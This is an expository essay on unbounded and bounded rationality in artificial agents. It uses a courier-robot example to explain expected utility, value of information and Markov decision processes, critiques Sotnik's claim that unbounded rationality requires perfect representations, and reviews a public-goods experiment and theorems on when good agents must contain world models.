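# Unbounded and bounded rationality in artificial agents, and what a perfect representation of the decision situation would require

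## Decision situations, representations and perfect rationality

Unbounded (or perfect) rationality and bounded rationality are two standards for judging how an agent chooses. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a firm, a chess program or a delivery robot. It is unboundedly rational if it always chooses the option with the highest expected utility and no limit on its knowledge or computing power affects the choice. It is boundedly rational if it chooses well with limited information, memory, computation and time. Philosophers and economists developed these ideas for people and firms. Computer scientists later applied them to artificial agents, which are programs and robots built to do a job or to simulate human decision-makers.

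Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed the field and found no unified definition of a rational agent. They separate rational reasoning, which follows the laws of logic, from rational behaviour, which achieves the best outcome (or best expected outcome), however it does so. A robot with almost no internal model of its surroundings could count as rational in its behaviour if it does the right thing, but to count as rational in its reasoning it would need something to reason with.

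### A courier at a river

Suppose a courier robot has to take a parcel across a river. The bridge takes 10 minutes if it is open and 40 if it is closed, because the robot then has to turn back and go round. The tunnel always takes 20 minutes. The robot cannot see the bridge from the fork between the two routes, and the bridge is open with probability 0.8.

| Option | Bridge open (0.8) | Bridge closed (0.2) | Expected time |
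|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 min | 40 min | 16 min |
| Tunnel | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min |

A decision situation consists of the options, possible states of the world, outcomes, probabilities and time limit that an agent faces when it must choose. Here, the time limit is the moment the robot reaches the fork. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, published by the economist Herbert Simon in 1955, gives a similar list, but it includes both the full set of alternatives and the smaller set that the chooser actually considers. For example, a ferry that crosses in 8 minutes belongs to the full set even if the robot's software has no entry for it.

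A representation is the internal structure that stands for the decision situation and that the agent uses to compute its choice. The courier's representation consists of only two routes, three travel times and one probability. It leaves out the river, the traffic and whoever lowers the barrier.

The cognitive architecture is the set of components by which the agent learns, remembers and decides. In the courier, a learning component might count the days the bridge was open and revise the 0.8, a memory would store the numbers, and a decision component would compare the expected times. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, use "architecture" more narrowly, for the machine that runs the agent's program. They also describe an agent from the outside, as a function from everything it has perceived so far to an action. Different programs can implement the same function. A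 robot that works out the expected times and a robot with a fixed instruction to take the bridge behave identically until the bridge starts to close more often.

### Expected utility

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

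Here *a* is an option, *s* a possible state of the world, P(s) the probability of that state, and u(a, s) the utility of what happens if the agent takes *a* and the state is *s*. Suppose utility falls by one unit for each minute the courier robot takes. The bridge has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−40) = −16 and the tunnel has −20, so the robot takes the bridge. It would do so whenever the probability that the bridge is open is above two thirds. At exactly two thirds, the two routes have equal expected utility.

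The usual justification for weighting outcomes in this way is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out. The theorem concerns preferences among prospects, which are lists of consequences with their probabilities, and it assumes three conditions.

- **Ordering.** The agent can compare any two prospects, and its preferences do not run in a circle.
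- **Continuity.** If one prospect is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then some gamble between the first and the third is exactly as good as the second. For the courier, a two-thirds chance of a 10-minute trip and a one-third chance of a 40-minute trip is exactly as good as a certain 20 minutes.
- **Independence.** If the agent weakly prefers one prospect to another, it still does after both have been mixed, in the same proportion, with a third.

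An agent whose preferences meet all three conditions ranks prospects as if it were computing expected utilities. The theorem restricts only the pattern of the agent's preferences, not the machinery that produces them, so it does not by itself show that a rational agent must represent probabilities and utilities internally.

Decision theorists have also taken seriously rules other than maximizing expected utility. One that Simon discussed alongside it is the max-min rule, under which the agent picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A max-min courier takes the tunnel because a worst case of 20 minutes is better than one of 40, and it doesn't need the figure of 0.8 to decide. What an agent needs to represent therefore depends in part on the standard it has to meet.

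The formula takes the agent's probabilities as given and does not assess their accuracy. Epistemic rationality concerns the accuracy of beliefs, while instrumental rationality concerns achieving what one values. The essay *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* compares epistemic rationality to drawing a map that fits the territory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* notes that some philosophers regard decision theory as a theory of instrumental rationality, one that determines which means an agent should take to its ends, given its beliefs about what will work.

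A courier that wrongly puts the chance of an open bridge at 0.5 expects the bridge to take 25 minutes and chooses the tunnel. That choice is rational given its belief, but the false belief adds 4 minutes to its average trip. If it had instead overestimated the chance at 0.95, it would have taken the bridge, as it would with an accurate belief, and lost no time. A courier that puts the chance at 0.8, wants to save time and still takes the tunnel has failed instrumentally. One that puts the chance at 0.8, takes the bridge and finds it closed has chosen rationally but been unlucky.

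### What it is worth to know

*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains the value of information as the benefit of learning how some uncertainty turns out before having to choose. If the courier knew each morning whether the bridge was open, it would take the bridge on open days and the tunnel on closed ones, averaging 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 minutes. Acting on its beliefs alone, it averages 16 minutes, so perfect information is worth 4 minutes a trip.

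All of that gain comes from the one day in five when the bridge is closed and the news saves the robot 20 minutes. On open days it would take the bridge anyway. The saving averages 4 minutes a day, so a call to the bridge keeper is worth making if it takes 3 minutes but not if it takes 5. (Where attitudes to risk matter, analysts have measured the value of information in more than one way, either by the rise in expected utility or by the most one should pay for the news. This complication doesn't arise here because the robot values every minute equally.) Doyle (1997), in *Bounded Rationality*, describes the general procedure, which is to estimate how much filling each gap in the agent's information would improve the decision, and then fill the gaps with the largest expected improvement.

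### Repeated choice and hidden states

The courier so far makes one choice. Most artificial agents make many, and each choice changes what they face next. The standard model of this is the Markov decision process, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define by four ingredients:

- a set S of states of the world
- a set A of actions
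- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking *a* in *s*.

The word "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Earlier history adds nothing. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the best policy maximizes expected reward over the long run, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a state under the best policy satisfies

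V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) ]

In words, the most an agent can expect from its current state is the highest sum, across its available actions, of the immediate reward and the expected discounted value of the next state. An algorithm can solve the equation by starting with rough values and applying the equation repeatedly until they stop changing much.

In the plain model, the agent always knows which state it is in, but the courier at the fork does not. A decision process is partially observable if the agent cannot see the state and receives only observations whose probabilities depend on it. An observation function gives these probabilities. In the approach of Kaelbling and colleagues, the agent keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, and updates it after each action and observation.

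In one example, an agent moves along a row of four squares with the goal in the third. The other three squares look alike, and a move goes the wrong way one time in ten. An agent that starts out thinking the three ordinary squares equally likely, moves east and does not see the goal should assign a probability of 0.10 to the first square and 0.45 each to the second and fourth. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to 0.736. The agent has learned a good deal about where it is, though it has observed only the absence of the goal. A correctly computed belief state holds everything in the agent's past that bears on its present position, so the agent can discard the raw history.

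An agent's regret is the expected reward of the best possible policy minus the expected reward of the policy the agent follows. Regret depends on the benchmark, so the benchmark needs to be stated. A courier that always takes the tunnel has a regret of 4 minutes a trip, or 400 minutes over a hundred trips, relative to the best policy for a robot that cannot see the bridge. A courier that always takes the bridge has no regret by this benchmark. Relative to the best policy for a robot that knows the bridge's state, the regret is 8 minutes a trip for the tunnel and 4 for the bridge.

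These definitions of the best policy assume that the agent already has a complete and correct model of how the world and its rewards work, which is how Kaelbling and colleagues set up the planning problem. They also say that having to list the states one by one is a weakness of their methods. For example, a city with thirty bridges, each open or closed, has more than a billion possible states.

### Two meanings of "unbounded"

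"Unbounded" can refer to information or to computation, and writers on rationality do not always say which they mean. The perfectly rational agent of economics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is unbounded in both senses. It has complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve whatever optimization problem results. Russell and Subramanian's perfectly rational agent only has to maximize expected utility given the information it has acquired, and they state that this does not require omniscience. By their definition, the courier that averages 16 minutes can be perfectly rational, although a better-informed one would average 12.

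However, Russell and Subramanian make no allowance for the time that computation takes. Their perfectly rational agent acts correctly at every instant, which leaves no time for working out what to do. If the courier stops at the fork for a minute to calculate, the trip takes 17 minutes. They conclude that no perfectly rational agent exists outside trivial environments. They propose bounded optimality as the goal instead, which means finding the best program that a given machine can run.

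A chess player can have full information about a position and still be unable to examine every way the game could continue. Both players see the whole board and know the rules, but Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage in which someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. More facts about the world would not help the bettor, because the digit already follows from what the bettor knows. Strict expected-utility theory therefore requires the bettor to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The theory assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

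The two limits interact in the representation. Doyle points out that the ideal requires a consistent preference order and probability measure over all possible contingencies, and that these may contain too much information for any computer to hold, even in an efficient format. Unlimited information is therefore of little use to an agent that lacks the memory to store it or the time to go through it.

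Much of the modern discussion starts with Simon's 1955 paper. The "economic man" of traditional theory, he wrote, has a stable system of preferences, enough skill in computation to find the best course of action, and knowledge that is "if not absolutely complete, … at least impressively clear and voluminous". Simon called this global rationality. It requires the chooser to attach a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the pay-offs, and know either the outcome of each option or the probabilities of its possible outcomes. It does not allow for unanticipated consequences. Simon proposed replacing it with behaviour that real organisms could produce with the information and computing capacity they actually have. For example, they could take the first option that is good enough, which later writers call satisficing. The term "bounded rationality" followed in 1957.

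Simon acknowledged that his evidence was thin. He claimed only that there was no evidence that people perform the classical computations in choices of any complexity, and he drew his alternatives from introspection and casual observation. The conceptual part of the paper has lasted better. Simon argued that part of an agent's environment lies inside the agent itself, because its speed and computing capacity restrict its choices just as external obstacles do. He also observed that an organism simplifies the world to choose, and that the discrepancies between its simplified model and reality help explain its behavior.

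The courier's representation has such discrepancies about both the world and the robot itself. It omits the ferry, an omission that slows every trip, and the colour of the barrier, which makes no difference. It also leaves out the robot's battery, the reliability of its sensors and the minute it might spend thinking at the fork. *The Doubly-Bounded Rationality of an Artificial Agent* (Sotnik, 2019) offered a framework for finding where human and artificial rationality diverge. Sotnik's work on such agents makes the strongest demand for both the world and the agent, requiring a perfect representation of the decision situation and of every component of the architecture that decides in it. How much of the world and of itself must the robot represent to choose rationally?

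## The argument that unbounded rationality needs perfect representations

Sotnik (2018) arrived at his demand for perfect representations while working on a different problem. His dissertation, *SOSIEL*, describes software agents that simulate how people decide. Its main case is villagers and forestry managers in a valley of the Ukrainian Carpathians. He wanted to know when such an agent decides as a person does, for the same reasons and not just with the same results. He uses perfectly rational agents as a standard of comparison, because psychologists find where people's knowledge or reasoning falls short by comparing their choices with those of an ideal agent.

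Most of the argument therefore concerns how well a program copies a person. This is different from how well the copy solves the person's problem, and several difficulties with the argument come from confusing the two.

### Mismatches

In Sotnik's usage, a property is a feature without which nobody could decide rationally in a given situation. It may belong to the situation or to the decision-maker's knowledge or cognition. Knowledge is what the decision-maker understands about the situation. Cognition is the ability to perceive, process and store that knowledge and use it to select a decision. A mismatch arises when the knowledge or cognition cannot represent some property of the situation accurately enough.

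Mismatches are more likely when a situation contains feedback loops or too many combinations of factors to go through, or when it changes while the decision-maker is still learning about it. The valley's foresters, for example, draw up ten-year harvesting plans for a forest in which the effects of felling can appear after unpredictable delays, or far from where anyone cut a tree. Mismatches can also come from the decision-maker's gaps and errors in knowledge, neurological limits and poor learning.

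A fault in learning or memory gives the agent a wrong picture of the situation, while a fault in the decision component leads to a bad choice even if the picture is right. If the courier's sensor fails in fog and records the bridge as closed on days when it is open, the courier's estimate of 0.8 drifts downward. If its software compares only the best case for each route, it will take the bridge even if the bridge rarely opens. Sotnik calls each such limitation a bound on rationality and the resulting tendency in behaviour a bias. People often respond to a mismatch with a heuristic, a shortcut in understanding or behaviour that works well if it suits the situation.

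### Two layers of boundedness

A program that simulates a person has limits that the modeller deliberately adds to reproduce the person's own, as well as limits that the modeller didn't intend. Sotnik calls the result doubly-bounded rationality and gives three causes for the gap between program and person: the modeller may not fully understand the person's limits, may not know how to model them, or may lack the technology to do so.

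Unintended limits can enter at any stage. Villagers may be unable to put what they know into words, or may misstate their reasons for an action. An interviewer who knows little about forestry may not know what to ask. The programmer then writes the answers as if–then rules, which may not be how people store knowledge. The programmer also has to choose settings such as how often an agent learns from its neighbours.

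The program's choice therefore depends on two representations, the person's mental representation of the situation and the program's artificial representation of that mental one. Sotnik sorts the ways either can succeed or fail into six categories. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the courier when the river has a bridge and a tunnel but no ferry.

| Category | Meaning | Courier's representation |
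|---|---|---|
| Total with perfect | Captures every essential property accurately and adds nothing | Both routes, all three travel times and the probability 0.8 |
| Total with gain | Captures every essential property but adds an unessential one | The same, plus the colour of the barrier |
| Total with simplifying substitutions | Covers every essential property, at least one in a simpler form | "Usually open" in place of 0.8 |
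| Partial with perfect | Captures at least one property perfectly and omits at least one | No entry for the 40-minute detour |
| Partial with gain | Captures some, omits some and adds an unessential one | No detour, plus the colour of the barrier |
| Partial with simplifying substitutions | Captures some, simplifies some and omits some | No detour, and "usually open" in place of 0.8 |

Each of the two representations can fall into any of the six categories, which gives 36 combinations. Sotnik notes that each category can contain infinitely many representations. The categories still don't cover a representation that simplifies one property and adds a superfluous one, or a plain error such as 0.6 instead of 0.8, which is wrong without being simpler.

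### The argument in steps

Sotnik states the requirement in two sentences. He writes that an unboundedly rational artificial agent needs a "total with perfect" representation, and that the same perfection must extend to "all components of the decision-maker's cognitive architecture". His reasons are spread over the rest of the chapter. Put in order, they run as follows:

1. An agent chooses by applying its cognition to its representation of the decision situation.
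2. Any mismatch between an essential property of the situation and the agent's knowledge or cognition bounds the agent's rationality.
3. An unboundedly rational agent has no such bounds, so it has no mismatches.
4. An artificial agent gets its representation and its cognition from a modeller, who copies them from a person.
5. An unboundedly rational artificial agent therefore requires a perfect copy of the person's representation and of every component of the person's cognitive architecture.

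Step 1 does not hold for every agent. The courier with a fixed instruction to take the bridge has no representation to compute from, but still makes the best choice as long as conditions stay the same. Sotnik's agents do compute from representations, so step 1 is a reasonable premise for them.

### What counts as essential

A perfect representation in this sense is far smaller than a copy of the world. The courier's representation can leave out the river and the traffic and still be perfect. But the claim that a rational decision requires all the essential properties is true by definition, because an essential property is defined as one that a rational decision requires. The interesting question is which properties are essential.

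A single fact can change what an agent can safely ignore. Suppose a ferry always crosses in 8 minutes. The bridge takes at least 10 minutes, so the ferry is faster whether or not the bridge is open, and the probability of 0.8 no longer matters. Without the ferry, the choice depends on that probability. A designer must therefore know about the ferry to decide whether the robot needs the number. Such decisions take a good deal of knowledge about the situation, but the agent doesn't need to have it, because the designer can make them in advance and give the robot only the result.

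It is also unclear how accurate each entry has to be. Sotnik defines a mismatch as a failure of *sufficient* accuracy, but a "total with perfect" representation meets a stricter standard because it captures every property completely and accurately. The courier takes the bridge on any estimate above two thirds, so 0.7 is accurate enough for this choice without being perfect. A courier that has never heard of the 40-minute detour also takes the bridge, and is no worse off for not knowing about it. An agent with no mismatches therefore has a representation that is good enough for the choice at hand, but not necessarily a perfect one.

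An agent needs more accurate beliefs if it has to choose well in many different situations. A courier that puts the probability at 0.7 expects the bridge to take 19 minutes, when the true average is 16. It still correctly chooses the bridge when the tunnel takes 20 minutes. But if roadworks change the tunnel's time to 18 minutes, the courier wrongly takes the tunnel and loses an average of 2 minutes a trip.

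### A perfect copy of a mistaken picture

The argument goes wrong at step 4, which moves from the situation to the person. For an artificial agent, "total with perfect" means a perfect copy of the person's mental representation. Suppose a human courier believes that the bridge is open only half the time. An agent with a perfect copy of the courier's representation believes the same and goes through the tunnel. It simulates the courier faithfully, but it is not unboundedly rational by Sotnik's own standard, because its representation mismatches the situation just as the courier's does.

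Of the 36 combinations, only the one with two perfect representations guarantees a perfect picture of the situation. The others can produce one only if their errors cancel out. For example, if the interviewer writes down "open eight days in ten" when the courier said five, the program ends up with the right probability because the two mistakes offset each other. Sotnik notes that unintended limits may similarly offset some of the intended ones and bring the program closer to the situation than the person is. A perfect copy of the person is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for unbounded rationality.

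The next chapter of the dissertation has a better formulation, in which unboundedly rational agents are those whose knowledge and cognition perfectly match the properties of the decision situation. It compares the agent directly with the situation, without relying on anyone's beliefs.

### Whose architecture?

The requirement about cognitive architecture has the same flaw. Sotnik writes of "the decision-maker's" architecture, and he uses "decision-makers" for people and "artificial agents" for the programs that simulate them. The sentence is therefore about how well a program reproduces a person's learning, memory and decision-making. If that person forgets things, or weighs losses more heavily than equal gains, a perfect reproduction does the same, and its rationality is bounded in the same ways.

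The sentence does not say that an agent must represent its *own* components, though it is easy to misread it that way. A replica of a clock has every wheel of the original but contains no drawing of them. Likewise, a program could reproduce every component of a person's cognition without holding a description of itself. Conversely, a robot could hold an exact description of its own circuits without thinking like any particular person.

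The premise about mismatches supports neither claim. It implies only that the agent's components must not introduce mismatches of their own. For example, memory must not lose a number that matters, and the decision component must compare the options correctly. An agent can meet these requirements without representing how its components work, just as a pocket calculator adds correctly without representing how it adds.

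An agent needs to represent a part of itself when that part is an essential property of the situation. If a courier robot's battery lasts only 30 minutes, it can't deliver the parcel when the bridge is closed, and it will choose wrongly if it doesn't represent its battery. Whether an agent could represent *all* of itself is a separate question, and logic may set limits on this that are unrelated to copying people.

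### Obstacles in practice

Sotnik explains why modellers fall short of perfect representations but does not show that they must always do so. Research can reduce all three causes he gives. He suggests, for example, interviewing more people and improving the methods for drawing out what they know, and he describes the technology as not *yet* available.

Two passages come closer to showing that a perfect representation is impossible in principle. One concerns "wicked problems", a term that the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber coined for problems so ill-defined that nobody can ever fully understand them or list all the possible solutions. Village heads in the valley face such a problem, because the forestry enterprises want to protect their position as the main employers while some residents want the valley to develop in other directions. If the claim about wicked problems is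 correct, nobody could represent the village heads' situation perfectly, but Sotnik reports the claim without arguing for it.

The other passage concerns open systems, such as people and societies, which outside forces can affect. Sotnik holds that nobody can completely validate a model of an open system, because some important forces may be unknown. A modeller might therefore have a perfect representation but be unable to confirm that it is perfect.

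Even if every step of the argument were sound, it would show only that if an agent is unboundedly rational, then its representation is perfect. Showing that no agent can have such a representation requires other premises, such as one about how many states a computer can list.

### Rational without knowing everything

The main objection to the argument rests on Russell and Subramanian's definition of perfect rationality, under which an agent maximizes expected utility given its own beliefs and need not be omniscient. A courier that takes the tunnel because it wrongly believes the odds are even can be perfectly rational by that definition. The error delays the courier but does not make its rationality bounded. If this is right, the premise about mismatches is false when the mismatch is in the agent's knowledge.

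Sotnik defines rationality as making decisions in accordance with one's goals, which the mistaken courier does. Taken alone, this definition seems to agree with theirs, but Sotnik also counts limits on understanding as bounds on rationality. He describes the ideal players of game theory as having all the necessary information, including what their opponents know and think.

The disagreement is partly about what "rationality" means, since a designer who worries about late parcels will want accurate beliefs whether or not rationality requires them. But it also affects how one diagnoses a failure. In Sotnik's terms, the lost minutes are evidence of bounded rationality, while in Russell and Subramanian's terms they may be evidence only of poor information, in which case the remedy is a better sensor rather than a better decision procedure.

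The word "perfect" also covers several demands that are worth separating.

- A representation is true if everything in it is correct. A courier that puts the chance of an open bridge at 0.5 has a false one.
- It is complete if it omits no option, state or outcome that matters to the choice. A courier that has never heard of the ferry may have a true representation, but not a complete one.
- It is coherent if its parts fit together, so that its probabilities add up to 1 and its preferences do not run in a circle.

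Omniscience goes beyond all three, because an omniscient courier knows whether the bridge is open this morning, while a courier with only the correct probability for every possible state does not.

Under this objection, the agent need not be omniscient or have true beliefs, but it must still use the information it has acquired. A courier that has found the bridge open on 80 days out of 100 and still believes the odds are even has not used its information.

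Unbounded rationality still requires some completeness. An agent can't weigh an outcome it doesn't know about, so omitting one out of ignorance isn't irrational. But a courier robot that knows about the 40-minute detour must include it in its calculation. It is less clear whether omitting an option is irrational. Russell and Subramanian define an agent's actions as those it can carry out in the external world, so boarding the ferry could be one of the robot's actions even if its software has no entry for it.

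The agent's probabilities must still be fully coherent. Suppose the courier's memory gives a probability of 0.8 that the bridge is open and 0.4 that it is closed. The formula then gives 24 minutes for the bridge and 0.8 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 = 24 minutes for the tunnel, although the courier knows that the tunnel always takes 20. Weights that add up to 1.2 do not give an expectation, so an agent that uses them cannot be maximizing one.

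The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that some epistemologists reject complete consistency as a standard for people, because nobody can check all their beliefs for contradictions. This is a reason to hold people and robots to a lower standard of coherence, but it doesn't apply to an unboundedly rational agent, which by definition has no computing limit that affects its choice.

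### A game in which giving nothing is rational

Sotnik tried out his framework on a public-goods experiment by Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*. In the version he used, ten people play ten rounds. Each round, every player receives some tokens and divides them between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account pays its owner 1. A token in the group account pays 3, which all ten players share equally, so each of them gets 0.3. If a player has *w* tokens and gives *c*, and the other nine give *C* between them, the player's payoff is

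π = (w − c) + 0.3(c + C) = w − 0.7c + 0.3C

A player loses 0.7 for each token they give, whatever the others do. If everyone starts with ten tokens, each player earns 10 when nobody gives anything and 30 when everyone gives everything. A player who keeps everything while the other nine give everything earns 37, and one who gives everything while the others give nothing earns 3.

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) point out in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* that giving nothing is the dominant strategy in a single round. It is also the only equilibrium of the ten-round game among fully informed players who want only their own earnings. No one has a reason to give in the last round, so no one gains by building goodwill in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Ten unboundedly rational players would therefore each earn 10 a round when they could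 have earned 30.

Players with less capacity can do better in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game Sotnik took as his model of unboundedly rational play. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem that if both players are finite machines whose number of internal states grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

The game also shows how little an agent sometimes has to represent. In a single round, a player who wants only tokens can ignore the other people and still make the best choice, because their gifts add 0.3C to the player's payoff whatever the player does. Sotnik holds that a complete understanding of the game in any round takes account of two essential properties, but this player needs only the first, which is that giving lowers the giver's own payoff. The second is the way the players' goals and expectations shape what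 they give.

Over ten rounds the others matter, because they may respond to what a player gives. If giving one more token now led the others to give three more in total later, the giver would lose 0.7 and gain 0.9. A token-maximizer playing with people who reciprocate would need to represent them to know whether giving nothing is best. If it knows the other players are unboundedly rational and selfish, it needs to know only that they will not respond.

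The prediction of zero also depends on the assumption that players care only about their own tokens, and Sotnik concedes that the experimenters did not tell them what to aim for. For each token given to the group, the giver loses 0.7 on balance and the other nine players gain 2.7 in total. Someone who values other people's gains at more than about 26% of their own (0.7 ÷ 2.7) therefore maximizes utility by giving everything, so generosity in this game is not in itself evidence of bounded rationality.

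### What people did, and what the artificial players did

Sotnik reports that in the ten-player games with a return of 0.3, the average contribution began at about half the tokens and declined without reaching zero. *Motives for Giving*, by Ashley, Ball and Eckel, reexamines the records of all 84 people in Isaac and Walker's experiment. These players gave an average of 44% of their tokens at the start and 36% overall, and contributions fell by about 3 percentage points a round. These figures combine groups of 4 and 10 players and returns of 0.3 and 0.75. Contributions were probably lower in the low-return games, since Isaac and Walker found that people gave less when the return was smaller.

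Arifovic and Ledyard (2012), in *Individual evolutionary learning, other-regarding preferences, and the voluntary contributions mechanism*, built artificial players whose contributions follow much the same course. Each Individual Evolutionary Learning agent keeps a collection of possible contributions. In every round it swaps one of them for another at random. It then compares random pairs and keeps two copies of whichever contribution would have done better in the previous round. It picks its actual contribution at random from the collection, so contributions that would have done well become more likely over time. The agent scores each possible contribution by a weighted sum of its own payoff and the group's average payoff, minus a penalty if it earns less than the average. The weights differ from agent to agent. Contributions start out random, averaging about half of the agents' tokens,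 and drift downward.

Sotnik judged this match to be a false positive. His test starts by listing where the people and the artificial agents depart from unboundedly rational behaviour. It then lists the mismatches that could explain those departures and the heuristics each group might have used in response, and compares the lists. An artificial agent fails if it behaves differently from people, or behaves the same way for different reasons.

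In his analysis, the Individual Evolutionary Learning agents behave as people do, but for different reasons. They use the average payoff of all ten players, which he says people had no way of knowing. They ignore how much they gave compared with what the group account paid them, which people could easily check. He attributes the close fit to the design, because the modellers used the human averages to help set the agents' weights, and the utility function lets contributions stay level or fall but never rise. In his terms, the unintended layer of boundedness made up for errors in the intended one.

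By contrast, Sotnik's own agents used information that people had, but they failed because their average contribution barely declined. This was partly because agents that became more generous offset those that became less so. He concluded that neither model represents the human players. In the 2019 article, Sotnik repeated this conclusion about the Individual Evolutionary Learning agents and wrote that replicating people's behaviour does not reliably show that a model represents their decision-making.

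The charge about the average payoff is weaker than it looks. The players did not know one another's endowments, but by Sotnik's own account they knew the total number of tokens in the game and how many went into the group account. They could calculate the average from these if they assumed that everyone earned the same for a token kept. For example, if ten players have 100 tokens between them and give 40, they keep 60 and the group account pays out 120, so the average payoff is 18.

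Sotnik also states that the players did not know at the start what return they would get on a token they gave. In the 1994 experiments, Isaac and colleagues showed each player a table of earnings from the group account. If the 1988 players had such a table, they could have seen before the first round that giving a token would lose them money.

Other evidence on the model is mixed. Ashley and colleagues found that people who had given more than the rest of their group reduced their giving more strongly than people who had given less increased theirs. This fits the agents' dislike of earning less than average. However, they found little sign of altruism, while the model's agents are altruistic in that they care about the group's average payoff. Against the charge that the fit comes from tuning, Arifovic and Ledyard report that their results resemble data from various experiments and change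 little when they vary the parameters moderately.

Sotnik is right that two very different processes can produce the same averages, but his test requires knowing how the people decided, which is still unsettled. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) list altruism, reciprocity and confusion among the plausible explanations for what people do in these games. Sotnik could not determine whether the players understood either essential property after the first round, and he entered "depends" for both. The test therefore cannot establish that the artificial players decided differently from people, though it does give a good reason not to infer from matching averages that they decided alike.

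## What good performance forces an agent to represent

Perhaps all intelligent behaviour could work like the courier's fixed instruction to take the bridge, which requires no representation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) traces this view to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that an agent can act intelligently by sensing and reacting, without learning explicit representations. Later "model-free" agents give this view some support. They learn which actions lead to reward without building an explicit predictor of what will happen, and some handle a wide range of tasks.

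If Brooks was right, a rational agent may not need a representation at all, let alone a perfect one. Several theorems address this question by assuming that an agent performs well and deriving what it must contain. In the most recent ones, a world model is an approximation of the environment's transition function, T(s, a, s′). It predicts what will follow from each action, so it contains more than a record of where the agent is now.

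### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control systems. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator that responds to a system, as a control tower responds to the traffic around an airport. The system is in state *s* with some fixed probability, the regulator makes a response *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. The regulator succeeds to the extent that it makes the outcome predictable, which Conant and Ashby measure by entropy:

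H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied.

If a regulator sometimes makes one response to a state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by more often choosing the response whose outcome is already more common. A regulator that minimises this entropy therefore varies its response to a state only when all the responses it uses lead to the same outcome. It can then keep one of those responses and drop the rest without raising the entropy, which leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state. Conant and Ashby count this rule as a model of the system, because the regulator's actions are the system's actions "seen through a mapping".

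This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. As Richens and colleagues point out, the rule can assign the same response to every state. A courier that always takes the tunnel is an optimal regulator by this definition, because every trip takes 20 minutes and the entropy of its trip times is therefore zero. A courier that knew each morning whether the bridge was open would average 12 minutes, but some trips would take 10 minutes and others 20, giving an entropy of about 0.72 bits. By the theorem's measure, the slower courier is the better regulator, even though it needs to know nothing about the bridge.

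Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that their result covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Other regulators may perform just as well without being models, though they are unnecessarily complex. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition of a model is so permissive that it applies even to systems that do not use one.

John Wentworth's 2021 essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* suggests that the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics. Wentworth repairs the theorem by replacing low entropy with high expected utility as the regulator's goal and, as *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains, by giving the regulator only imperfect knowledge of the system's state. The best response then depends on the regulator's evidence only through the probability it gives each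 state. This version still permits a regulator that always does the same thing.

His stronger version adds a memory, in which the regulator has to store information about its evidence before it learns which of many possible decisions it will face. If those decisions are varied enough, it has to store the full set of probabilities.

Suppose the courier reads a weather forecast, stores one note about the bridge, and learns the tunnel's travel time only when it reaches the fork. If the tunnel always takes 20 minutes, the courier only has to note whether the chance of an open bridge is above two thirds. If roadworks can make the tunnel take anything from 10 to 40 minutes, it has to note the probability.

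### When the environment changes

A causal model represents what causes what, so it predicts the effects of an intervention that changes the environment. Researchers already knew that an agent with a causal model of its environment can find a low-regret policy after such an intervention. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove the converse in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. If an agent achieves low regret across a large set of interventions, its policies contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model. If the agent has no regret, the reconstruction is exact.

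For example, suppose cars queue at the fork on exactly the days when the bridge is closed. The closures may cause the queues, or the keeper may close the bridge when too many cars are waiting. The robot's experience fits both explanations equally well, and under either one the robot does best to take the tunnel when it sees a queue.

Then a market opens at the fork, and cars queue on the road every day. If closures cause queues, the bridge is still open on 80% of days, but the queue no longer indicates whether it is open, so the robot should take the bridge. If queues cause closures, the bridge is now always closed, so the robot should take the tunnel. A robot that gets the direction of causation wrong loses an average of 4 minutes a trip in the first case and 20 in the second.

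The theorem requires many such changes. A courier that only had to deal with the market could manage with one extra instruction about market days.

### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions
- the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions
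- the transition probabilities do not change over time
- the agent can see which state it is in.

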